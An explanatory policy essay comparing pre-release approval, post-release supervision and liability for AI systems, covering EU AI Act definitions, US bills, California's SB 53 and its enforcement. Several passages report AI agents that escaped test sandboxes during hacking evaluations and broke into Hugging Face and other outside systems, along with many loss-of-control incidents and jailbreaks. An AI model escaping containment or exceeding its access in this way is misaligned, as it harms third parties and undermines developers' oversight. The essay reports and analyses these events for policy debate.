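# Whether and how early commercial release of AI systems should trigger regulatory review

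## What release, immaturity and review mean

Every company that builds an artificial intelligence (AI) system has to decide when other people can start using it. At that point, testing may be unfinished, the developer may know of faults it has not fixed, and the filters against misuse may be only a few weeks old. In a regulatory review, a public authority, or an auditor it licenses, examines the system to decide whether to permit, restrict or correct its use. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether early release is a good reason for a review, and whether the review should happen before release or after something has gone wrong. The systems in dispute include chatbots, image generators, self-driving cars, software that reads medical scans, and frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time).

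"Release" and "immature" are both vague in this dispute. A company can "release" a model to a dozen security firms or to the whole internet. A critic who calls a product "immature" may mean that nobody tested it or that it failed testing.

### Stages of release

A new system usually reaches one audience after another. The developer's own staff come first, and they often use it for real work as well as testing. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls this internal deployment and gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for six months before its public release. Some systems are only ever used internally. Outside testers, such as contractors, academics or a government laboratory, get access to look for faults. In a limited preview, selected customers use the system for their own purposes. A public beta is open to anyone who signs up and carries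 a warning that the product is unfinished. The developer removes that warning at general release.

A developer can skip any of these stages or stop halfway, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. The model was Anthropic's most capable at the time and unusually good at finding security holes in software. Anthropic gave it to a consortium of technology companies but not to the general public, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). On Amazon's cloud service, only organizations on an allow-list could use it. The aim was to let companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software repair their code first, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

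How much access people get is separate from the release stage, which describes who gets access and when. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, through a cloud service or API (an interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. The levels differ in whether the developer can withdraw access. A company that hosts its own model can quickly cut off an abusive customer, or all customers, but it loses that power once others have copies of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. So a "limited" release of weights to a hundred universities may be harder to undo than a general release through a website.

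### Where the law draws the line

Whether a preview counts as a release can determine what a developer must publish and when. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bipartisan bill that LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists as pending in committee. It defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available in commerce to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition excludes access given to a third party "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. In CounselStack's legal database, the copy of California's existing frontier model statute begins its definition of "deploy" in much the same way.

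Under the bill, a developer would have to publish a report before or when it deploys a new model, covering the model's intended uses, its restrictions and the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill's threshold for "catastrophic" is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Internal use and outside testing come before deployment, so the public may know nothing about a model during those stages. The government would know a little more, because large developers would have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use, normally every three months.

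A public beta is clearly deployment under this definition. Limited previews are harder to classify. A bank that runs the model over its own software to look for vulnerabilities is using it, but the bank probably also tells the developer how the model behaved, and which of these is the "primary purpose" depends on facts that the developer largely controls. The drafters seem to have anticipated part of this problem, since a developer that deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons may delay the public report as long as the Commerce Department gets it on time.

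The European Union's AI Act relies on a phrase from product law, "placing on the market". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as first making an AI system or general-purpose model available in the Union. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. The marked-up text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments left both definitions unchanged. The Commission's *General FAQ*, which does not bind the courts, counts release through an API, download, cloud service or app as placing on the market. It also counts some internal use, if the developer's processes are essential to a service it provides to others or affect people's rights.

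On a plain reading, a free beta counts as much as a paid product. Only the *first* supply counts, so a preview for a handful of European customers would already place a model on the market, and its general release months later would not do so again.

The Act does not cover research, testing and development before that point, except for testing in real-world conditions. It is not always clear what counts as real-world testing. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* gives the example of a hospital that runs an AI system in "silent mode", where it takes in live data but displays no output. The hospital may be conducting a real-world test in the legal sense even though no doctor acts on the results.

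Internal use is a harder case. The Act also applies when a provider puts an AI system "into service", which includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the Union. Pistillo regards the coverage of internal deployment as an open question and offers a reading on which the Act covers it unless the developer built and runs the system solely for scientific research. Under Recital 97, one of the Act's explanatory notes, the duties on models don't apply to purely internal processes that affect nobody else's rights or services, but they should always apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's class for the most capable models.

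A current case depends on how these clauses are read. In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's broke into those of three outside organizations. The Commission, which can fine developers under the Act, sent both companies requests for information. Lawyers contend that the research exemption covers testing, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). But people familiar with the matter say the break-ins could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the lawyers are right, rules that start at release will not cover harm that a system does to outsiders during testing.

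### Four kinds of immaturity

Suppose a company sells an app that analyzes a photograph of a mole and advises whether to see a doctor. The app is *untested* in one important respect if nobody tried it on dark skin before it went on sale. It is *knowingly faulty* if the company found that it misses melanomas under fingernails and sold it anyway, perhaps with a warning in the instructions. It is *unreliable in use* if it did well on sharp clinic pictures but gives different answers for two phone photographs of the same mole.

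The remaining kind of system is *weakly safeguarded*. For example, a chatbot might answer every honest chemistry question correctly but also explain how to make a nerve agent if the user asks for it as a scene in a novel. Inputs that get past a model's safeguards in this way are called jailbreaks.

Each complaint a critic might make requires different evidence. Test records show which tests a developer left out. Internal reports and emails can reveal a known fault, though outsiders may not be able to obtain them. Unreliability may appear only when people use the system in the field, and weak safeguards show up when someone deliberately attacks them, which the industry calls red-teaming. The complaints also differ in seriousness, and not always in the expected order. A known fault is the only one the seller can warn people about, so it may not be the worst of them, even if it sounds that way.

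Outsiders see little of this evidence, so they judge a product by its label, its age and the failures they happen to come across. A screenshot of an absurd answer spreads just as widely whether the system gives such answers once in ten uses or once in ten million. Fluent prose misleads people in the opposite direction, because a chatbot that writes like a careful professional seems finished.

Measured immaturity is better evidence than an impression, but measurement has limits. If testers run 1,000 conversations with a chatbot and see no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level (solving (1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.003). A service that handles a million conversations a day might therefore give about 3,000 dangerous answers daily despite having shown none in testing. Even that calculation assumes that the test conversations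 resemble real ones.

A mature product is not necessarily a safe one, either. Anthropic documented Mythos Preview in a 244-page model card, a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had never before published a model card without selling the model. Anthropic held this one back because it was "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in existing code. A successor, Mythos 5, went at first to a small group of vetted partners "given its capabilities", according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. More polish would not have helped, since a more reliable tool for breaking into systems is also more reliable for attackers. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, likewise, safety measures are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, whether or not the product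 is finished.

### Evaluation, oversight and liability

Pre-release evaluation takes place before a system reaches customers, when the developer holds nearly all the information and outsiders depend on what it shows them. In Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, President Trump asked developers to volunteer for such an evaluation. The government gets 30 days with a new model before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This is before a limited preview and well before general sale. An evaluation is weaker than an approval regime, under which nobody may release a system until an authority permits it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal that would make evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's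 testing centre, compulsory, but CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could ship if CAISI missed its deadline. Reviewers who are too strict reduce the developer's sales and make the public wait for something useful, while if they pass a bad system, the harm falls on users and bystanders, some of whom may have trusted it more because it passed.

Post-market oversight starts once the system is in use, and covers monitoring, incident reports, investigations, restrictions and recalls. At this stage a regulator depends on others to report what they know, because the developer has the system's logs, but the hospital knows what happened to the patient and the police know about the crash. Under the AI Act, according to the definitions that the European Commission publishes, "serious incidents" include death, serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches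 of fundamental-rights law, and serious damage to property or the environment. A recall under the Act means getting a system returned, taken out of service or disabled, which is fairly easy for a hosted chatbot but nearly impossible for weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Errors harm early users and those around them first, because no one can see a pattern until some harm has happened.

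Liability, a legal duty to compensate people whom a system harms, applies last, when someone sues, though the prospect of paying may make a developer careful long before that. No official has to judge in advance whether the system was ready. The injured person has to show what the system did and why, mostly from records the developer holds, so the outcome depends heavily on how far a court will force the developer to disclose them. A successful claim moves the cost of the error to the developer or its insurer, but the victim bears it if the claim fails for lack of proof or because the developer has no money. The House bill's fine of up to $1 million per violation per day would punish a developer for failing to report even if no harm followed, but it is no substitute for compensation.

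A country can use all of these together, so the dispute is over who decides whether to release a system. Under the House bill, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the developer reviews its own risk assessments and decides whether to deploy the model, with outside audits and emergency government orders as a check. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomes the government's power to halt a deployment but doubts that laboratories with a "strong incentive to release risky AI systems" should make the first decision. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) goes further, proposing that regulators run the tiers of access, a job that earlier schemes for staged release left to developers.

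Positions on early release differ over who should decide that a system is ready, and on what evidence. Supporters of approval want an authority to decide from test results before anyone buys the system. Supporters of supervision let the developer release it first and have the authority decide afterward, using evidence from actual use. Those who rely on liability leave the judgment to a court after someone has been injured, and those who would leave timing to developers trust the company's own tests and its customers' reactions. The decision is difficult under all four approaches because the developer knows the most about its system but also has the most to gain from selling it, while outsiders without that interest usually lack the knowledge.

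## The case for government approval before release

Supporters of government approval argue that an AI system might contribute to irreversible harm, and that its developer profits from an early release while most of the people at risk gain nothing from it. They add that tests can reveal some of the danger beforehand, so an authority with no stake in the sale should review the results and decide whether to approve the system before the public gets access. The argument is weakest in its claim about tests and in its inference that, because tests are useful, an official should make the decision.

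Supporters usually take drug regulation as their model. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat, after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance but not whether it was poisonous. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving frontier models, recounts that the company had shipped 633 crates before doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths and an American Medical Association laboratory found that the medicine contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. More than 100 people had died by the time the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) retrieved the remaining stock. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress also required clinical trials of safety and effectiveness.

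The story fits the argument almost too well. The harm was irreversible, the company had skipped a test that would have delayed its sales, and an ordinary toxicity test showed that the product was poisonous once someone ran one.

Irreversibility supports requiring approval before release for only a few AI systems. Some of the harm they might do would be permanent, since a developer can't take back a pathogen design that a user has copied, just as it can't recall downloaded weights. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, argues for compulsory vetting because of catastrophes of this kind. Sexton concedes that they are "still theoretical", though the abilities behind them, especially in hacking, already exist. A chatbot that gives out a false train timetable also does some damage, but its developer can fix the fault the next day.

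The claim about incentives is ordinary economics. *Certified Safe* argues that competition rewards developers for skimping on safety, and that the risks fall on whole populations while a few companies get the benefits. In a 2025 press release from Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, Senator Richard Blumenthal complained that AI companies had "rushed to market with products that are unsafe for the public". Customers punish a developer whose product fails often, but they are unlikely to punish one for taking a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, because they almost never find out about it.

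Tests of AI models are harder to rely on than toxicity tests, which give much the same result whoever runs them and were already available to chemists in 1937. *Certified Safe* says the main obstacles to its own plan include writing a complete list of requirements for release and designing reliable experiments to show that a model meets them. Without these, a regulator would have to approve or refuse models largely on judgment.

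Even good tests would not show that an official should decide, since the developer could publish the results and let customers judge. Sexton points out that intelligence agencies may have classified information about a model's safety that customers will never see. I think the strongest reason for an official to decide, though, concerns missing evidence.

Requiring approval before release gives developers a reason to test for dangers, because they cannot sell a product while that evidence is missing. Without the requirement, they can release a product even if nobody has tested it for a particular danger. Massengill would probably have tested whether its drug was poisonous if it could not have sold it otherwise.

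### How a gate would work

*Certified Safe* adapts the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) procedure for certifying new aircraft designs. Sexton also cites nuclear technology and cars as precedents, but cars are a poor precedent because American carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator steps in afterward.

A regulator first has to know which models to cover. *Certified Safe* proposes covering any model whose developer intends to train it with more than some large amount of computing power. Two bills in Congress set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations, which would take about 116 days on ten thousand chips, each running continuously at 10^15 operations a second. A developer can tell before training starts whether such a rule applies. But the threshold may catch many safe models, because computing power measures size rather than danger. Sexton would define frontier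 models by both training volume and capability. This is more accurate, but someone would have to test a model's capability to find out whether the rule covers it.

The developer would apply for approval before training the model. It would describe the model, provide a timetable, estimate how the model's abilities will grow, and show that agreed safety and security measures are in place. Applying this early guards against theft, since a spy who copies the weights has the whole model even if the developer never sells it.

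During a model's training, the regulator would draw up the requirements for legal release, and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. Suppose one requirement is that the model gives a novice no real help in growing a dangerous virus. The developer could give two groups of novices the same laboratory tasks, one group with the model and the other with only a search engine, and compare how far they got. The regulator would check the method and the result. It would also have to decide how large a difference is too large and, unlike aviation authorities, would have no long record of accidents to learn from.

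If the results met the requirements, the regulator would issue a "deployment card" stating how the developer may release the model, along with instructions for keeping it safe afterward. The regulator could also choose something between full approval and refusal. Sexton wants trusted defenders of critical infrastructure to get new models first, and every decision to block or release a model to be time-limited and as reversible as possible.

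A developer that thinks a refusal is wrong needs a way to appeal it. Sexton's memo sets out no appeal, but an approval law could borrow from the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill on frontier models that has rules for contesting an emergency ban. Under the bill, officials must hand over the information they relied on and carry the burden of proof at a hearing. A court can later review a final order on a fast schedule. The burden-of-proof rule would fit poorly in an approval law, because approval puts that burden on the developer.

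An approval rule also has to specify which updates need a new review. Reviewing every change to a hosted model would make the process endless, but exempting all changes would let a developer get a cautious version approved and make it far more capable the next month. The House bill sets the threshold at a "substantial modification", such as releasing the weights or adding a feature that calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk.

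Sexton says that any vetting scheme should be not only tiered and flexible but also mandatory, comprehensive, continuous after release, as transparent as practicable, able to use classified information, and light enough not to deter competition. Some of these requirements conflict. An evaluation that relies on secret intelligence cannot be very transparent, and a comprehensive evaluation takes longer than a narrow one, a delay that is hardest on small developers.

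Sexton leaves open who should do the vetting. CAISI has easier access to secrets, but it would need far more than its $15 million budget, and it answers to the White House. Independent verification organizations (IVOs), private auditors licensed by the government, would be further removed from politics. But the companies they audit would pay them, and Sexton worries that under a badly designed scheme they would approve systems without real scrutiny.

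### Two bills in Congress

Neither of two prominent American bills would require government approval before release, although press coverage of one suggests that it would. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the bill would prohibit releasing a model until it met required safety criteria.

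The text contains no such criteria. The developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and hand over the code, training data, weights and design details on request. The penalty for releasing a model without doing so would be at least $1 million a day. The department would test the model against attackers as skilled as "sophisticated malicious actors" and give the developer a formal report. The developer could then release the model even if the results were very poor.

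The U.S. Senate bill gives the department no deadline for finishing a test. If officials treated an unfinished test as incomplete participation, they could delay a release for months without refusing it or giving a reason.

The sponsors said they wanted to gather information for Congress. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, including any licensing requirements, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) praises the bill partly for the "situational awareness" it would support. The bill was still with the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Senator Marsha Blackburn's broader 2026 bill has sections with matching headings.

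Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan took a different approach in the FRONTIER Act of July 2026. Most of its duties apply to companies rather than to individual models, and they increase with the size of the company.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
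| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Retain a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months |

The yearly audit checks whether a company has followed its own framework. The IVO judges whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough, including for models the company uses only internally. When an IVO recommends a correction, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The U.S. House bill requires this response but does not clearly require the company to make the correction.

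A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or loss of control of the model, once it has good reason to believe one has happened. An IVO also has 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary after determining that a very large developer's model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's release, its use inside the company, or even its development. The process starts with a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The Secretary can issue it without warning if the danger leaves no time to give one. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with a new finding. Courts may set aside a final order as arbitrary, but before the Secretary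 issues one, they can hear only constitutional challenges. Violating an order costs up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation can bring ten years in prison.

Sexton objects that nobody in this system has to answer the question "should this model be blocked?" before a model reaches the public. The text supports this objection. IVO reports mostly follow a fixed schedule and assess a company's practices, so a new model could go on sale months before the next report. An IVO must file an extra report within seven days of determining that new information has overturned its earlier conclusions. This helps if the auditor is diligent, but the release can go ahead in the meantime. The Secretary can act only against a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". Models that might be dangerous, but that nobody has tested properly, can therefore stay on sale, and these are the models that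 approval is meant to cover.

The bill would also prevent states from adding the missing approval requirement themselves. They could no longer make certification or any other approval a condition of release in order to reduce catastrophic risk. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that California recently enacted its own laws on IVOs and AI auditors. Under the bill, the state could not use those laws to require such approval.

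The U.S. House sent the bill to two committees on July 23, 2026, and had taken no further step by September 9. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. In September, Semafor described a rival Senate draft from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune as the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it would address catastrophic biological and nuclear threats.

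### China's filing system

China already has something close to an approval regime for public AI services. According to *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), the government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022. In 2023 it extended the system to all generative AI services open to the public, requiring them to pass a security assessment and register before launch. By Loesel's account, regulators designed registration as a light requirement. It became a license in practice because they began to withhold registration until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its conformity with "core socialist values".

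Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, presents China's approval system as a warning to Washington. The system also shows that a government can require approval before release in a large market and keep that requirement in place. Chinese companies have continued to release strong models, so the requirement has not stopped development. But the system is poor evidence about catastrophic risk, because officials who concentrate on whether a chatbot's political answers are acceptable could easily approve a model that is very good at breaking into computers.

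### Delay, political misuse and large firms

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Center for Data Innovation), Castro points out that the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, while AI development cycles often last only months. At the FAA's pace, a developer would have replaced its model long before approval arrived.

The comparison overstates the problem. *Certified Safe* describes an FAA process that begins when a manufacturer proposes a design and continues through ground and flight tests of prototypes, so much of that time probably overlaps with work the manufacturer would do anyway. The review of an AI model could also overlap with its training. Still, the FDA takes six to ten months to review a new drug after its trials are finished, and even that would be slow for AI. Sexton accepts that government agencies can be far too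 slow but names no deadline for the vetting. This is a serious gap, because a review that adds three weeks is a very different proposal from one that adds a year. A law could let developers release a model whenever the regulator misses its deadline, but then an understaffed regulator would approve models by default.

A government that can block a company's main product also has power over the company. Castro cites Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, which would have gone very differently if the government could easily have held up all of Anthropic's commercial releases. Loesel expects the conditions for approval to shift over time, from requiring safeguards against cyber weapons to requiring companies to explain why a model disagrees with federal policy. Castro also rejects the analogy with drugs, arguing that AI models are closer to publishing, where American law generally punishes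 harmful speech afterward instead of licensing it in advance.

Sexton replies that the government already has a veto and uses it without clear rules, as when it suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 after another company reported a jailbreak. Published tests would at least give developers a standard to hold officials to. This is a fair point about the present, but the objection still stands. If release required approval, officials could do the same damage by waiting, without having to issue an order and defend it.

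Careful drafting could address some of these objections. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would make an emergency order the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An approval law could include a similar clause and keep its tests narrow. The U.S. Senate bill's tests are broader and would cover risks such as "significant erosion" of civil liberties and healthy labor markets, on which officials of different parties are unlikely to agree. Narrow tests would also weaken the objection about speech, since a model's ability to take over a power station's controls has little to do with the opinions in its output.

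Compliance costs weigh less on a company with billions in revenue, so requiring approval might protect the leading developers from newcomers. The leaders' support for regulation adds to this suspicion. *Certified Safe* counts chief executives of AI companies among the public supporters of approval, and LaCasse reports that OpenAI was lobbying Congress in September 2026 for mandatory safety requirements, though not necessarily for approval.

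High thresholds address much of the worry about burdening small companies. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin said the FRONTIER Act covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". By contrast, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets no minimum for revenue or spending, and it covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a system above the computing threshold. A small company that retrained somebody else's open model could face the same daily fines as the company that built it. But high thresholds also let a cheap model with a dangerous ability escape review, and the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them.

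No threshold deals with models from abroad. Castro expects foreign developers to keep releasing downloadable models whatever Congress does, and would rather spend the effort on repairing insecure software. Sexton would require vetting for any laboratory that wants to release a frontier model in the United States, but American regulators can do little about a model file on a foreign server. Vetting could still allow time for those repairs if the most dangerous abilities appear first in the models it covers. How much time depends on how quickly developers it does not cover catch up.

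## The case for supervision after release

Supporters of supervision would let developers release a system without permission. In exchange, developers would have to publish what they know about the system and report serious incidents, and a regulator could investigate, restrict or recall it. Supporters doubt that approval before release works, because it relies on tests, while much of what goes wrong with an AI system depends on who uses it and for what.

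The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software performed well in its developer's validation but far worse in hospitals. An official who saw only the validation results would have had little reason to reject it.

Real use also reveals rare faults faster than testing does. A test of 1,000 conversations will almost certainly miss a fault that appears once in 100,000, but a service that handles a million conversations a day will produce about ten examples on its first day. Supervision works only if someone recognizes one of those examples as dangerous and reports it to the developer or a regulator.

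### The evidence dilemma and resilience

*Trust but Verify*, a report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that governments risk entrenching policies that don't work if they act early, and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The report proposes making companies produce evidence first. Because developers have much of the technical knowledge, the government would trust them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies would then check the companies' claims.

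California's frontier AI law, SB 53, follows this approach, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute comparison of the three laws, John Bailey calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The approach has supporters close to both industry and government. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another now works at the California office that receives incident reports, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

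The dilemma is a good reason to collect evidence, but it doesn't settle when to collect it. The sponsors of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill also want evidence for later laws, but they would get it by testing models before release. Supervision after release is better only if the harm done while evidence is collected is small enough to accept, or if the government can stop it quickly.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reach a similar position by a different argument. They expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organizations change. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want society's safety to depend mainly on aligning models or keeping them out of the wrong hands. They want a range of defenses and consider resilience the most neglected of them.

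In the earlier Knight Institute essay, resilience means preparing before harm occurs to limit the damage. A hospital that can run on paper for a week loses less in a cyberattack, whichever model the attacker used. Such preparation protects people against foreign models and downloaded weights, which one country's approval regime can't reach. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can "buy valuable time", but they object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal, and give resistance to self-driving cars as an example.

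Their essay announces a research organization and doesn't propose a particular system of supervision. There is also a tension in it, because if organizations change slowly, they will be slow to build resilience too. A hospital may still be replacing its old software several model generations from now. That is some reason to delay the few releases that would otherwise arrive well before the defenses are ready.

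### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

A large developer first has to publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, with thresholds close to those in the FRONTIER Act. According to Brookings, the framework must also cover the security of unreleased weights and the developer's response to incidents, and the developer must review it every year. The developer decides what the framework promises, but has to keep to it after publishing it.

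When a developer releases a new frontier model, or substantially modifies an old one, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and outsiders' role in them. It can put all of this in a system card, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) points out. The developer can release the model before anyone in government has read the report.

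After release, the developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The deadline falls to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists four kinds of incident:

- someone tampers with a model and this causes serious harm
- a catastrophic risk becomes a real event
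- the developer loses control of a model and people get hurt
- a model deliberately evades its developer's safeguards

Members of the public can report incidents too. But the California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law, so a model's users may never hear about them.

Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large. The law also gives the state no power to restrict or recall a model, so it provides the disclosure that supporters of supervision ask for without the means to act on it.

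### Enforcement in California

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place.

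OpenAI answered that a model needs those safeguards only if it can also work alone over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had only proxy tests for this kind of autonomy, not a definitive one. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It is unclear whether the Midas Project filed a formal complaint with the state or only made its accusation publicly.

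When a law enforces a company's own promises, the company has a reason to make them vague. The Midas Project's next accusation was easier to check, because any reader of OpenAI's system cards can see whether they include the risk tiers it promised. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework in which it promised to give every new model a tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had assessed both models under an older framework, which has no category for loss of control, and told the reporters it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. The Midas Project raised the matter within two weeks of Astra's release. The law therefore did make the missing tiers easier to notice,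 but no penalty under SB 53 has become public so far.

The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July 2026, between the two accusations, and SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. The models escaped from a test environment while OpenAI was measuring how well they could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the duty to report loss of control applies only when there is injury or catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes this kind of safety evaluation. California officials also considered the hack below the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. In August, OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California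 after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older laws. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena at the end of September. Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, almost four months after the company disclosed the Hugging Face hack. The suit accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, and seeks court orders that would change how the company operates. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said Bonta was singling the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

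According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The article gives the penalty as $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. It would be far larger if the court counted every misled user. The court orders, and the profits that Bonta wants OpenAI to give up, probably matter more to the company than a $400,000 penalty.

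In December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would lower SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. The bill would also make companies disclose loss-of-control incidents and let a state agency shut down a model in an emergency, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). SB 53 does not provide that shutdown power.

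### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union has gone further than California. Its AI Act imposes duties before a model goes on the market and creates a power to withdraw the model later, but it doesn't require the European Commission's permission for release.

Since August 2, 2025, the provider of any new general-purpose model has had to prepare technical documentation that covers how it trained and tested the model, and give companies that build on the model the information they need. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models pose "systemic risk". Providers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply.

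The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model (including through simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

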